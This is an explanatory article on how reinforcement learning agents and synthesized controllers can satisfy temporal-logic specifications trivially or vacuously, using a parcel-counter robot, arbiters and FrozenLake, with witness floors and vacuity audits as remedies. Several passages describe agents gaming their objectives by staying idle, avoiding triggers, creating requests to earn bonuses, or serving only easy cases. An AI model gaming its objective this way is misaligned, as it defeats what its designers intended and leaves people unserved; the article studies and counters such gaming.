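# Preventing trivial satisfaction of reinforcement learning specifications

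## How can an agent satisfy its specification without doing the task?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A programmer usually writes the reward by hand, for example giving plus ten for reaching a shelf and minus five for a collision. Specification-guided reinforcement learning instead starts from a formula in a formal logic, such as "eventually reach the shelf and always avoid obstacles", and trains the agent to make that formula true as often as possible. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that hand-written rewards mix two problems, what the agent should accomplish and which signals will help it learn, and that a formula lets the designer state the goal directly.

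A precise formula can still omit something its author took for granted. If a cleaning robot's only requirement is never to break a vase, it can meet that requirement by staying on its charger. This is an example of trivial satisfaction, which means meeting a specification while doing little or none of the work its author intended. It can happen even when the simulator has no bugs and training succeeds.

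### Agents, episodes and returns

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action and not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. If every episode lasts H steps, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

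J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{H−1}],

where the average runs over the episodes that π generates. Many systems also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

The designer connects states with formulas through a labelling function, which lists the relevant facts that hold in each state ("at the shelf", "parcel delivered"). A trace is the sequence of labelled states from one run, and a specification is either true or false of a trace. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a trace it produces satisfies the specification.

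### The temporal operators

Most of these specifications use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then":

- G p (always): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
- X p (next): p holds at the next step.
- p U q (until): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

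The warehouse task above becomes F shelf ∧ G ¬obstacle. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) gives examples from a game world modelled on Minecraft. One is "if it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight", written as G(night → shelter).

Computer scientists first used LTL for programs that run forever, so its original traces are infinite. Training episodes usually end, and some formulas mean something different on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi describe these differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. X p is false at the last step whatever p is, because there is no next step. On an infinite trace, G F p means that p recurs forever, but on a finite trace it means only that p holds at the last step, because no later step remains in which p could hold. The conditional formula G(p → F q) still means that whenever p holds, q holds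 then or later, by the end of the trace.

### From a formula to a reward

An agent collects reward step by step, whereas the truth of a formula depends on the whole trace. A finite automaton can track the formula one step at a time. It has a handful of internal states and moves between them as it reads each label. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in one of them. Camacho and colleagues convert a formula into such an automaton and attach rewards to its moves to make a reward machine. The conversion can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though software for it exists.

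*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The reward machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state. Reaching the coffee moves it to a second state, from which reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The agent has to see the machine's state as well as its own position, because the best move from a given square depends on whether it has the coffee. When it sees both, the reward again depends only on the current situation and action, so standard learning algorithms apply.

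The simplest reward of this kind is the sparse acceptance reward, which pays 1 at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise. Its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the specification, so a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises that probability. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that, for tasks with a fixed horizon, translating the formula into a reward preserves optimality.

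The drawback is that the agent may train for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers often add shaping rewards for partial progress, but at least one common form of shaping does not induce an idle agent to work. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) analyses a scheme that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation and rewards the agent at every step with the change in potential. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the last potential minus the first. In Bacchiani's scheme, the last potential has one value for acceptance and a lower one for rejection, so the expected return is c + kP, where P is the probability of acceptance, c is the same for every policy, and k is positive. The shaping may change how fast the agent learns, but it does not change which policies are best.

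Infinite traces are harder to reward faithfully. An automaton accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which states the run visits infinitely often. According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), an accepted run almost surely ends up in an "accepting end component", a region of the combined system that the agent enters and never leaves. Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a region can fail, because the region can contain a smaller loop that does not meet the acceptance condition. An agent that circles there forever collects the maximum reward without satisfying the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues also report a proof that, for some infinite-horizon specifications, no discounted reward function is guaranteed to produce the right optimal policy when the MDP is unknown.

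### Safety, progress and vacuity

Even a perfectly faithful reward can favour an agent that does nothing. Much depends on what sort of requirement the formula expresses, and the usual classification comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. A safety requirement demands that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation shows after finitely many steps and no continuation can repair it. A progress obligation, which they call a liveness property, demands that something good eventually happens, and here every finite beginning still has some continuation that meets the demand. (De Giacomo and Vardi find "liveness" a poor fit for finite traces, since by the end of the trace an unmet "eventually" is as plain to see as a collision.)

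Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety property can never require that something eventually happens. An agent trained on G ¬collision alone can therefore satisfy its specification with probability 1 by standing still, provided it starts clear of obstacles, has an action that keeps it where it is, and faces nothing that will run into it. No policy can score higher, and any policy that crosses the warehouse with even a small risk of collision scores lower.

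The obvious addition to a safety condition is a goal, which some specification languages require. In SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan and colleagues use, every formula is built on an "Eventually" clause, and users add safety conditions to it with "Ensuring", so "never collide" is not a valid formula on its own.

But many practical requirements are conditional, calling for a response only after some trigger, known as the antecedent. Alpern and Schneider call this pattern "leads-to", meaning that any event of one type is eventually followed by an event of another. By their definition it is a liveness property as long as the second event is possible, but they note that it also holds on a run where neither event ever occurs. An agent can therefore satisfy a liveness requirement of this kind without making any progress.

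Hardware engineers met the same pattern when checking circuit designs against temporal formulas. In *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, Armoni, Fix and colleagues consider the formula "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds in any system where nobody ever sends a request. They call such satisfaction vacuous, meaning that some part of the formula has no effect on whether it holds. Replacing "eventually a grant" with "false" gives a stronger formula, G ¬request, which means that no request is ever sent. A system without requests satisfies this formula too, so the part about grants does not affect the result. They quote the verification group at IBM's Haifa laboratory, in whose experience vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, its specification or its environment.

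In circuit checking, the design is fixed, and a vacuous pass usually means that somebody made a mistake. A reinforcement learning agent, however, may have some control over whether the trigger occurs. If avoiding the trigger raises its score, training will push the agent to avoid it.

Trivial and vacuous satisfaction often occur together, but they are different. The motionless warehouse robot satisfies G ¬collision trivially but not vacuously, because "¬collision" affects whether the formula holds: if it were replaced with "false", no trace could satisfy the formula. Conversely, an agent in the Minecraft-like world might work all day gathering wood and iron, yet satisfy the rule about sheltering at night vacuously because the episode ends before dusk.

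### The parcel robot

A robot runs a parcel counter. At the start of each episode it chooses whether to open the counter or keep it shut. If it opens, a customer places a request with probability 0.8, and the robot delivers a requested parcel with probability 0.9. If the counter stays shut, no request comes. The specification is

G(request → F delivered),

or in words, every request leads to a delivery before the episode ends. It looks like a sensible description of good service.

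The automaton for this formula needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". It starts in "nothing owed", which is the accepting state. An unmet request moves it to "delivery owed", and a delivery moves it back. If the robot never opens, the automaton stays in the accepting state for the whole episode.

| Robot's choice | What happens | Probability | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
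| Counter shut | No request | 1 | Satisfied |
| Counter open | No request | 0.2 | Satisfied |
| Counter open | Request and delivery | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Satisfied |
| Counter open | Request, no delivery | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Violated |

The probability of satisfying the specification is 1 with the counter shut and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 with it open. Under the sparse acceptance reward, these are also the expected returns, so keeping the counter shut is strictly optimal. Shaping of the kind Bacchiani analyses would change the returns to c + k and c + 0.92k without changing their order.

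Making the robot more reliable does not reverse the preference for a shut counter either. If requests arrive with probability r and the robot delivers with probability d, opening the counter scores 1 − r(1 − d), while keeping it shut scores 1. With r = 0.8, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the score for opening from 0.92 to 0.992, which is still below 1. Only flawless delivery brings a tie, so the objective never favours opening the counter. The score also rises when requests become less likely. If the robot could open at an hour when r is 0.1 instead of 0.8, with d still at 0.9, its score would rise from 0.92 to 0.99 while the expected number of deliveries per episode fell from 0.72 to 0.09.

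The idle policy is the optimal solution to the problem the designer set, so a learner that settles on it is working correctly. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that its simple tabular form converges to an optimal policy provided it keeps trying every action in every state. For the parcel robot, the estimates settle at 1 for "shut" and 0.92 for "open". Early in training the robot might well open the counter, because the chance that its first five openings all satisfy the specification is about 66 percent, and the two options look equally good until an opening fails. After fifty openings, the chance that none has failed is under 2 percent, so more training makes the idle policy more likely.

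To get an open counter, the designer has to change the objective. One option is to demand an interesting witness, which is a run that satisfies the specification and in which the delivery clause was needed. The designer can also replace standard templates that have a scope, such as "after Q, always p", with stronger versions that fail if Q never happens. Other options are to add a progress obligation such as F delivered, or to require the trigger itself with F request. Some designers leave the formula alone and penalize the agent for inactivity or for every time step that passes. Deadlines and counts can keep a robot from putting off every delivery until the last step of the episode, or from making one delivery and stopping, both of which "eventually" allows.

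## What is an interesting witness, and can an objective demand one?

If the counter never opened, nobody could request a parcel, so a hundred logs from the parcel robot might all satisfy G(request → F delivered). To learn whether the robot does its job, the designer needs a log in which somebody requested a parcel and received it. Such a log is an interesting witness because it would have violated the specification without the delivery.

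The idea comes from model checking, in which a program takes a formal model of a design and checks whether every possible run satisfies a temporal formula.

### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

When a formula fails, a model checker prints a counterexample, a run that breaks the formula, and engineers can trace the fault from there. Most tools offer no comparable evidence when the formula holds. Armoni and colleagues recount how engineers learned to distrust such passes. Early work concentrated on antecedent failure, as when a formula about requests passes because no request ever comes. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design.

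The usual defence was to write extra checks by hand. For a rule about requests and grants, an engineer would also use the model checker to find out whether any run contains a request. One commercial tool, FormalCheck, searched for triggering conditions that could never arise. Hardware engineers now often write such a check as a "cover" statement, which tells the tool to look for one run on which a chosen event occurs. A cover statement takes little effort and is easy to read, but it checks only the triggers that somebody thought to list.

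### One replacement is enough

Beer and colleagues also defined a part ψ of a formula φ as having no effect if φ still holds no matter which formula replaces ψ. Applying this definition directly would take infinitely many checks. In *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003), Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi reduced the number to one for each part of the formula.

The test depends on the polarity of ψ, which is whether ψ stands under an even or odd number of negations in φ. Under an even number, making ψ true at more steps can only help φ to hold, so the hardest replacement for ψ is "false". Under an odd number, the effect is reversed and the hardest replacement is "true". If φ still holds with the hardest replacement, it holds with any other. The formula with the hardest replacement is called the strengthening of φ with respect to ψ, written φ[ψ ← ⊥].

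For the parcel robot, the conditional "request → F delivered" is shorthand for "¬request ∨ F delivered". Since "delivered" is not negated, the test replaces it with "false", which reduces the specification to G ¬request, as in the example of requests and grants. Negating this gives the witness formula, F request. A trace that satisfies both the specification and the witness formula contains at least one request and a delivery for every request. The robot produces such a trace with probability 0.72 when it opens the counter and never when it keeps it shut.

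The designer can also audit the other half of the conditional. In the rewritten formula, "request" stands under one negation, so the test replaces it with "true" and gets G F delivered. On infinite traces the two audits look like this:

| Audited part | Replacement | Strengthened formula | Witness formula | Can an idle run be a witness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | false | G ¬request | F request | No |
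| request | true | G F delivered | F G ¬delivered | Yes |

The audit of "request" catches a robot that hands out parcels forever, whether or not anyone wants them, because it has no run on which deliveries stop and so has no witness. A robot that never opens passes this audit because its deliveries never start. The audit is weaker on finite traces, where F G ¬delivered means only that no delivery happens at the last step. A designer worried about idling therefore has to audit "delivered", and a report that a specification has an interesting witness is of little use unless it names the part that was audited.

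The replacement test can give the wrong answer when the same proposition occurs twice. Armoni and colleagues give the example G(p → p), which holds in every system whatever p means. Replacing only the first p with "true" gives G p, and replacing only the second with "false" gives G ¬p. Both can fail, so an audit that checks one occurrence at a time could wrongly classify the formula as meaningful. They instead replace every occurrence of p with one new variable and require the formula to hold for every pattern of truth values the variable could take along the run. This gives the same answers as Kupferman and Vardi's test when each part of a formula has a single polarity, but the answers can differ for a requirement such as "the light is on exactly when the counter is open", in which both propositions have mixed polarity.

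Engineers do not treat every vacuous pass as a fault. IBM's group found a real problem behind each of its vacuous passes, but Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity results highly and consider others meaningless. For example, a rule about evacuating a building in a fire should hold vacuously on nearly every day, because there is no fire.

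### Formulas that are vacuous in every system

Some formulas contain a part that could never matter. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, give the example

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

Since the system is always either busy or not busy, this is only a long way of writing G F grant. They call a formula inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to one of its own strengthenings. They also consider a definition that sounds weaker, under which every system that satisfies the formula does so vacuously, possibly because of a different part each time. The two definitions are equivalent, because if each part mattered in some system that satisfies the formula, those systems could be combined into one in which every part matters.

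Fisman and colleagues note that the proof fails for a system with exactly one run, and they give "p or q" as a counterexample. On any single run that satisfies it, at least one of p and q is dispensable, although neither is dispensable in general. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment also produces only one trace. Suppose a robot may fetch a part from either of two shelves, F shelfA ∨ F shelfB. A witness for "shelfA" must visit only A, and a witness for "shelfB" must visit only B. A designer who demanded both witnesses would force the robot to alternate between shelves for no practical reason.

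Checking for inherent vacuity requires no system or training. For LTL formulas it takes polynomial space, the same bound as checking satisfiability. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, checked benchmark specifications written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL that synthesis tools handle efficiently. They found that vacuities were common and that removing them could significantly reduce synthesis time. Industrial requirements may have fewer vacuities. A related check, for requirements that other requirements make vacuous, was run on more than 200 requirements from ten automotive components at Bosch. It found one case in the nine components it could analyse.

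It is worth checking that φ and φ[ψ ← ⊥] are not equivalent before building a witness for ψ into an objective. If they are equivalent, no trace can satisfy φ and violate the strengthened formula φ[ψ ← ⊥], so no trace can meet the objective's requirement for a witness. The parcel specification passes this check because a trace with one request and one delivery is a witness for "delivered".

### Why ordinary synthesis needs the same help

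Reactive synthesis turns a formula directly into a machine. The designer divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the machine sets. The synthesis program must find a machine that satisfies the formula whatever inputs arrive. As in reinforcement learning, an automatic search picks one solution out of many, and the formula may not distinguish the useful ones from the rest.

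Balachander, Filiot and Raskin (2023), in *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, illustrate this with an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. Inputs r₁ and r₂ are the clients' requests, and outputs g₁ and g₂ are the grants. The core specification is

G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂),

which means that the clients never hold the resource together and every request eventually leads to a grant. They gave it to three synthesis tools, Acacia-Bonzai, BoSy and Strix. All three returned the same machine, which grants each client access in turn and ignores the requests. The machine is correct, but its trick is the reverse of the parcel robot's. It serves everybody constantly, so that nobody's request can go unmet.

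Adding formulas can exclude that machine. The Strix demonstration site proposes three further groups of clauses against unsolicited grants, and Strix produces a better arbiter when they are included. Balachander and colleagues find this nine-state arbiter more complex than the task needs and doubt that LTL is a good language for this kind of guidance.

### Requiring witnesses in synthesis

Non-vacuous synthesis automatically adds a requirement for witnesses to the specification. LTL cannot express this requirement. A system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when all of its runs do, so removing runs never makes a satisfied formula false. But removing the only interesting run does make "some run is interesting" false. Adding F r₁ to the arbiter's specification would not work either, because the machine would have to guarantee that client 1 makes a request on every run, and it does not control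 the client's requests.

The developers of non-vacuous synthesis use two operators from a richer logic called CTL\*: A, "on every run", and E, "on at least one run". Their target has the form

A φ ∧ E ¬φ[ψ₁ ← ⊥] ∧ … ∧ E ¬φ[ψₙ ← ⊥],

where ψ₁ to ψₙ are the propositions of φ, with their negation signs where they have them. Every run must satisfy the original specification, and for each ψ at least one run must violate the corresponding strengthening. Different runs may serve as witnesses for different parts.

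Strengthening the arbiter's rule for client 1 with respect to r₁ gives G F g₁, so the machine must have a run on which grants to client 1 eventually stop. The machine that grants to each client in turn has no such run. If a machine does have one, its grants must depend to some extent on the inputs, because it can stop granting to client 1 only when no request from that client is outstanding.

The search builds on bounded synthesis, in which the user fixes how many states the machine has and a constraint solver chooses the transitions and outputs. To enforce the "every run" part, the solver must assign numbers to pairs of machine states and automaton states in a way that is possible only if no run violates φ. To enforce an "at least one run" part, it marks a path through the machine. The numbers on that path must repeatedly count down to an accepting state of the witness automaton, which proves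 that the path is a witness. Each witness adds its own set of numbers, but the asymptotic complexity does not change.

In practice, the extra constraints make synthesis slower. The developers ran ordinary and non-vacuous synthesis on 164 benchmark specifications with a one-hour limit. Ordinary synthesis found machines for 85 of them, and the non-vacuous version ran out of time on three of those 85. The non-vacuous version also took longer on average, and most of the extra time was spent in the constraint solver.

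### How non-vacuous can a system be?

Requiring one witness for each part is a weak condition, because a machine could react sensibly to a single peculiar sequence of inputs and ignore the clients otherwise. The developers therefore also compare machines. Machine M₂ is at least as non-vacuous as M₁ if, for every witness formula, each input sequence that leads to a witness in M₁ also leads to one in M₂. It is strictly less vacuous if, in addition, some input sequence leads to a witness only in M₂. Their program, which extends the synthesis tool PARTY, can start from one machine and repeatedly search for a less vacuous one until it finds no improvement at the current size.

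Each improvement to the arbiter removes some grants that no client requested. The first machine grants the two clients in turn. A later one can keep granting one client while the other makes no requests, but if neither client ever makes a request, it leaves client 2's grant on forever. The least vacuous machine with up to four states turns that grant off too.

The comparison checks whether one machine's set of input sequences includes the other's, not how many sequences each set has, so it cannot rank two machines that each have witnesses the other lacks. In one of the developers' examples, the machine must switch on at least one of two outputs at its second step. If no request arrives, a witness for one clause needs the first output off, and a witness for another clause needs the second output off. A machine can provide either witness but not both. Each choice is least vacuous, and the ordering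 does not favor either.

There may also be no least vacuous machine. For another specification, the developers construct a machine for every number k that yields a witness when an opening run of at most k requests is followed by silence. The machine for k + 1 does everything the machine for k does and handles one more case, but needs one more state, and this sequence never ends. "As non-vacuous as possible" is therefore not a well-defined goal in general, although a least vacuous machine always exists for a fixed number of states because there are only finitely many candidates.

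### The arbiter experiments

The developers wanted to know whether non-vacuous synthesis comes closer to what a designer intends. Intentions are hard to measure, so they tested this indirectly. They took three complete specifications for two-client arbiters, deleted some clauses, ran non-vacuous synthesis on what remained, and checked whether the resulting machine satisfied the deleted clauses.

- The "next" arbiter grants access at the next step exactly when a client asks, on the assumption that the clients never ask together. Ordinary synthesis from the shortened specification behaved very differently from the complete version. After three rounds of improvement, the non-vacuous tool produced a machine that satisfied the full specification.
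- The "full" arbiter eventually answers each request. The deleted clauses forbade unnecessary grants, and the tool recovered them after four rounds.
- The "Pnueli" arbiter keeps a grant on for as long as the client keeps its request on. The shortened version allowed the machine to turn on a grant and never turn it off. One round was enough to get a machine that met the original.

In all three cases, the machine differed from the one synthesized from the complete specification but satisfied the same clauses. The developers stress that recovery is not guaranteed in general. They had no industrial users to study, and they leave the user to decide when the machine is good enough.

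Three successes out of three is encouraging but weak evidence. All three systems are small arbiters, and the developers chose which clauses to delete. In at least two cases, the missing clauses ruled out unrequested grants, which a witness for "request" also discourages. These results don't show whether witnesses would recover another kind of missing clause, such as a limit on waiting time.

Balachander and colleagues prefer to let the user supply the interesting runs. They added two short examples to the core arbiter specification. The first begins with no requests and no grants, which excludes the machine that grants in turn. The second shows both clients asking at once and receiving access one after the other. Their algorithm then produced the simple arbiter that they would have written by hand. They also prove that, for any machine that meets the specification, some reasonably small set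 of examples would lead their algorithm to produce it. They suggest combining the two methods, so that a tool proposes witnesses and the user confirms which are desirable. That would help with clauses like the fire rule, for which nobody wants a witness in normal operation.

### Who controls the trigger?

An arbiter cannot prevent its clients from sending requests. If the audit concerns the grant g₁, the strengthening is G ¬r₁ and the witness formula is F r₁, which contains only an input. Every machine has a run that satisfies F r₁, whatever the machine does, because synthesis considers all input sequences and some contain requests. The developers of non-vacuous synthesis remark that such witness formulas add no usable information.

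In reinforcement learning, the labels are not divided into inputs and outputs, and the parcel robot decides whether requests can arrive at all. The arbiter satisfies F request without doing anything, but the idle robot fails it. The useful witness formula for the arbiter is "the grants eventually stop", which the idle robot satisfies without effort. Someone who audited the parcel counter only for "the grants eventually stop", and left out F request because it seemed worthless for the arbiter, would accept a robot that keeps the counter shut.

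The meaning of "some run" also changes. An arbiter must handle every input sequence, however unlikely, whereas a policy in an MDP produces traces with certain probabilities. The closest translation of "at least one run is a witness" is therefore "a witness has nonzero probability." Let q be the share of episodes in which the parcel robot opens. Its satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.08q, and a witness occurs with probability 0.72q. Any q above zero meets the requirement, but a smaller q always gives a higher satisfaction probability, so there is no best policy. Training would push q as close to zero as the learner's precision allowed.

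### A floor on the witness probability

A designer can avoid this by setting a witness floor w, a minimum for the probability W(π) that policy π produces a trace that satisfies φ and violates φ[ψ ← ⊥]. The problem becomes maximising the satisfaction probability of π subject to W(π) ≥ w. The floor constrains the policy as a whole, so individual episodes may still be idle. Requiring the trigger on every trace is stricter but has problems of its own.

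Tracking the witness requires only one more automaton state. The automaton for the parcel specification had the states "nothing owed" and "delivery owed". The designer splits "nothing owed" into "nobody has asked yet" and "everyone who asked has a parcel". Episodes that end in either of these new states satisfy the specification, but only those that end in the second are witnesses.

When the MDP is known, planners can solve such problems exactly. In *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) give an algorithm that decides whether a single policy can satisfy each of several temporal properties with at least a given probability. If one can, the algorithm constructs it in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, although the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas that express the properties. The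 algorithm first turns each property into the goal of reaching certain states, then solves a linear program over the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state.

Such a policy may have to choose at random. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, one action reaches goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never goal 2, a second reaches goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never goal 1, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. Suppose the policy must reach goal 1 with probability at least 0.55. If it always takes the same action, it has to take the first, which never reaches goal 2. If it chooses between the first and third with equal probability, it reaches goal 1 with probability exactly 0.55 and goal 2 with probability 0.25.

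Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, add certificates with which a user can check the answers to such queries independently. (Their "witness" is a small part of the MDP that suffices to establish the answer, and has nothing to do with interesting traces.)

With a floor of 0.1, the parcel robot must open the counter in a share q of episodes such that 0.72q is at least 0.1. The smallest such q is 0.1 / 0.72, or about 14 percent, which gives a satisfaction probability of 1 − 0.08 × 0.139, or about 0.989. Opening more often would lower this probability, so the optimal policy opens the counter in exactly the minimum share of episodes and keeps it shut in the other 86 percent.

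| Witness floor | Episodes with the counter open | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 13.9% | 0.989 |
| 0.36 | 50% | 0.96 |
| 0.72 | 100% | 0.92 |
| Above 0.72 | No policy qualifies | – |

The floor removes the completely idle policy, which neither shaping nor better delivery skills could do. But the designer has to choose the amount of work in advance, and the specification doesn't indicate how much to require. A floor that is too low leaves the counter closed to most customers, while one above 0.72 makes the problem unsolvable. A designer who does not know the request and delivery rates cannot calculate that limit beforehand.

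A more skilled robot needs to open less often, because each opening is more likely to yield a witness. If requests arrive with probability r and the robot delivers with probability d, it must open in w/(rd) of the episodes to meet a witness floor of w. With w = 0.1 and r = 0.8, raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this share from 13.9 to 12.6 percent.

Forbidding random choices solves the problem only when the robot's options are coarse. If the robot must either always open or never open, it can meet the floor of 0.1 only by always opening. But if it could pick its opening hours, it could open every day at an hour when the chance of a request is just 0.12. It would then produce witnesses with probability 0.108, just above the floor, and satisfy the specification with probability 0.988.

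### Training against the floor

A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing the probabilities and needs a single reward, so it cannot just solve the linear program. One common approach adds a bonus λ for each witness to the reward of 1 for satisfying the specification. Keeping the counter shut then earns 1, and opening it earns 0.92 + 0.72λ. These are equal when λ is 1/9. The robot never opens the counter if λ is smaller and always opens it if λ is larger. At exactly 1/9, every mixture earns the same, so the reward does not favor the 14 percent that the floor requires.

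A training program can adjust λ during training, raising it when witnesses are too rare and lowering it when they are plentiful. A robot that always takes the higher-reward option would then switch between always open and always shut. The average over training could match the floor even though no single policy along the way did, and the policy the designer deploys would depend on when training stopped.

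For this robot, a fixed bonus well above 1/9 gives a better result than the floor, because it keeps the counter open all the time. It does this by changing the objective so that the robot accepts more violations in exchange for more service, which may well be what the designer wanted. The bonus also rewards requests that lead to deliveries, whoever causes the requests, so an agent that can prompt requests itself may create work in order to complete it. A floor encourages the same behaviour whenever creating a trigger is the easiest way to reach the minimum.

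Even an honest robot can choose which episodes produce its witnesses. Suppose half of all episodes involve light parcels, which the robot delivers with probability 0.99, and half involve heavy ones, which it delivers with probability 0.7. The robot knows which kind it has before it opens, and requests still arrive with probability 0.8. Meeting a floor w lowers the satisfaction probability by w(1 − d)/d, where d is the delivery probability. For a floor of 0.1, the loss is about 0.001 with light parcels and 0.043 with heavy ones, so the best policy opens in about a quarter of the light episodes and in none of the heavy ones. The satisfaction probability is then 0.999 and the floor is fully met, but anyone with a heavy parcel to collect always finds the counter closed.

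A separate floor for heavy parcels would close that gap, but only if the designer thought of heavy parcels. Other gaps would remain, such as difficult customers or awkward times of day, and each new floor must again be low enough to be achievable. Designers can also use the replacement test after training to see which parts of a specification a policy exercises, as Bacchiani does with traces from learned policies.

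## How can one tell whether a trained policy satisfied its specification trivially?

Training usually ends with a satisfaction probability and an average return. A parcel robot that never opens its counter can score perfectly on both, so telling it apart from one that does its job requires examining the traces. In a September 2026 preprint, Bacchiani describes an audit to determine whether the policy satisfied the formula, whether the clause of interest mattered on the satisfying traces, and what explains the answer.

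### Measuring vacuity on the traces that succeed

The audit uses the strengthened formula φ[ψ ← ⊥] from the replacement test. If a trace satisfies φ but violates the strengthened formula, then it needed ψ. The conditional vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its satisfying traces that did not need ψ:

V(π) = 1 − P(trace violates φ[ψ ← ⊥] | trace satisfies φ).

The score ranges from 0, when every successful trace needed the clause, to 1, when none did. It leaves out failed traces, so frequent failure cannot make a policy look non-vacuous, and a policy that never satisfies φ has no score.

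A parcel robot that always opens its counter satisfies the specification with probability 0.92 and makes a requested delivery with probability 0.72, so its score for "delivered" is 1 − 0.72/0.92, or about 0.22. If the robot always keeps the counter shut, the score is 1. The policy that just met a witness floor of 0.1 scores about 0.90, even though it satisfies the specification with probability 0.989.

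A designer can estimate the score from ordinary logs. In *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime*, Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2024) label each rule at each time step as active, satisfied, inactive or violated. They trained an agent to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest, and plotted when each trace triggered the rule G(key → F open_door). Of 25 traces from the twentieth training iteration, four never reached the key, one reached it and opened the door, and the other 20 violated the rule. The rule therefore held on five traces, four of them vacuously, which gives a score of 0.8. The 20 percent satisfaction rate alone would overstate the agent's skill fivefold, since the agent reached the key and opened the door in only 4 percent of traces.

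A high rate of vacuous passes, in which a requirement's trigger never occurs, does not prove that the agent avoided the trigger. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes tests of a simulated automatic transmission against four requirements. One of them forbids the gearbox from leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of shifting into it. In 1,994 of 2,000 test runs, no such shift occurred in the period that the requirement covered. Two of the other requirements had 1,989 and 1,996 vacuous runs out of 2,000. The test inputs seldom produced the triggering conditions, and the gearbox had not been trained to avoid them.

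### Did the policy have an alternative?

In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman distinguish two explanations for a vacuous pass. Under strong vacuity, no input to the system could make the clause matter, so engineers should re-examine the system and the specification. Weak vacuity depends on the chosen tests, and more tests may remove it. A learned policy may also pass vacuously because it avoids the clause's trigger even though it could reach it, in which case running the same policy for more episodes will not help.

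To find out whether a less vacuous policy was possible, Bacchiani computes an environmental floor, the lowest vacuity score that any policy can reach while satisfying φ with probability at least η. For a candidate score v, a linear program like the one for witness floors checks whether any policy can score v or lower while meeting that probability requirement. A binary search over v then finds the floor. If a policy scores well above the floor, the environment allowed a much less vacuous one that also met the requirement.

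The floor depends heavily on η, as the parcel robot shows:

| Required satisfaction probability η | Most often the robot may open | Environmental floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 62.5% | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 12.5% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

At η = 1, only the shut counter qualifies, so the floor is 1 and the idle robot's vacuity appears to come entirely from the environment. At η = 0.9, most of the same vacuity is attributed to the policy. An auditor should therefore compute the floor at the satisfaction probability the designer would accept in practice, and preferably at several values.

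In the audit, Bacchiani also compares each learned policy with the other learned policies whose satisfaction probability is within 0.02 of its own and whose return from the environment's ordinary task reward differs from its own by at most 5 percent of the range of returns. The policy's excess vacuity is its score minus the average score of those other policies.

### Two paths across the frozen lake

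FrozenLake is a standard small grid world in which an agent has to cross the ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds two marked squares, "act" and "reset", and the specification

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

One path reaches the goal in eight moves and never touches "act". Another also takes eight moves, but it crosses "act" and later "reset". Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task return. Replacing "reset" with "false" gives

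F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act.

The path that avoids "act" still satisfies this formula, so its vacuity score for "reset" is 1. The path through both squares violates it and scores 0. Since a perfect policy can score 0, the environmental floor is 0 even at η = 1.

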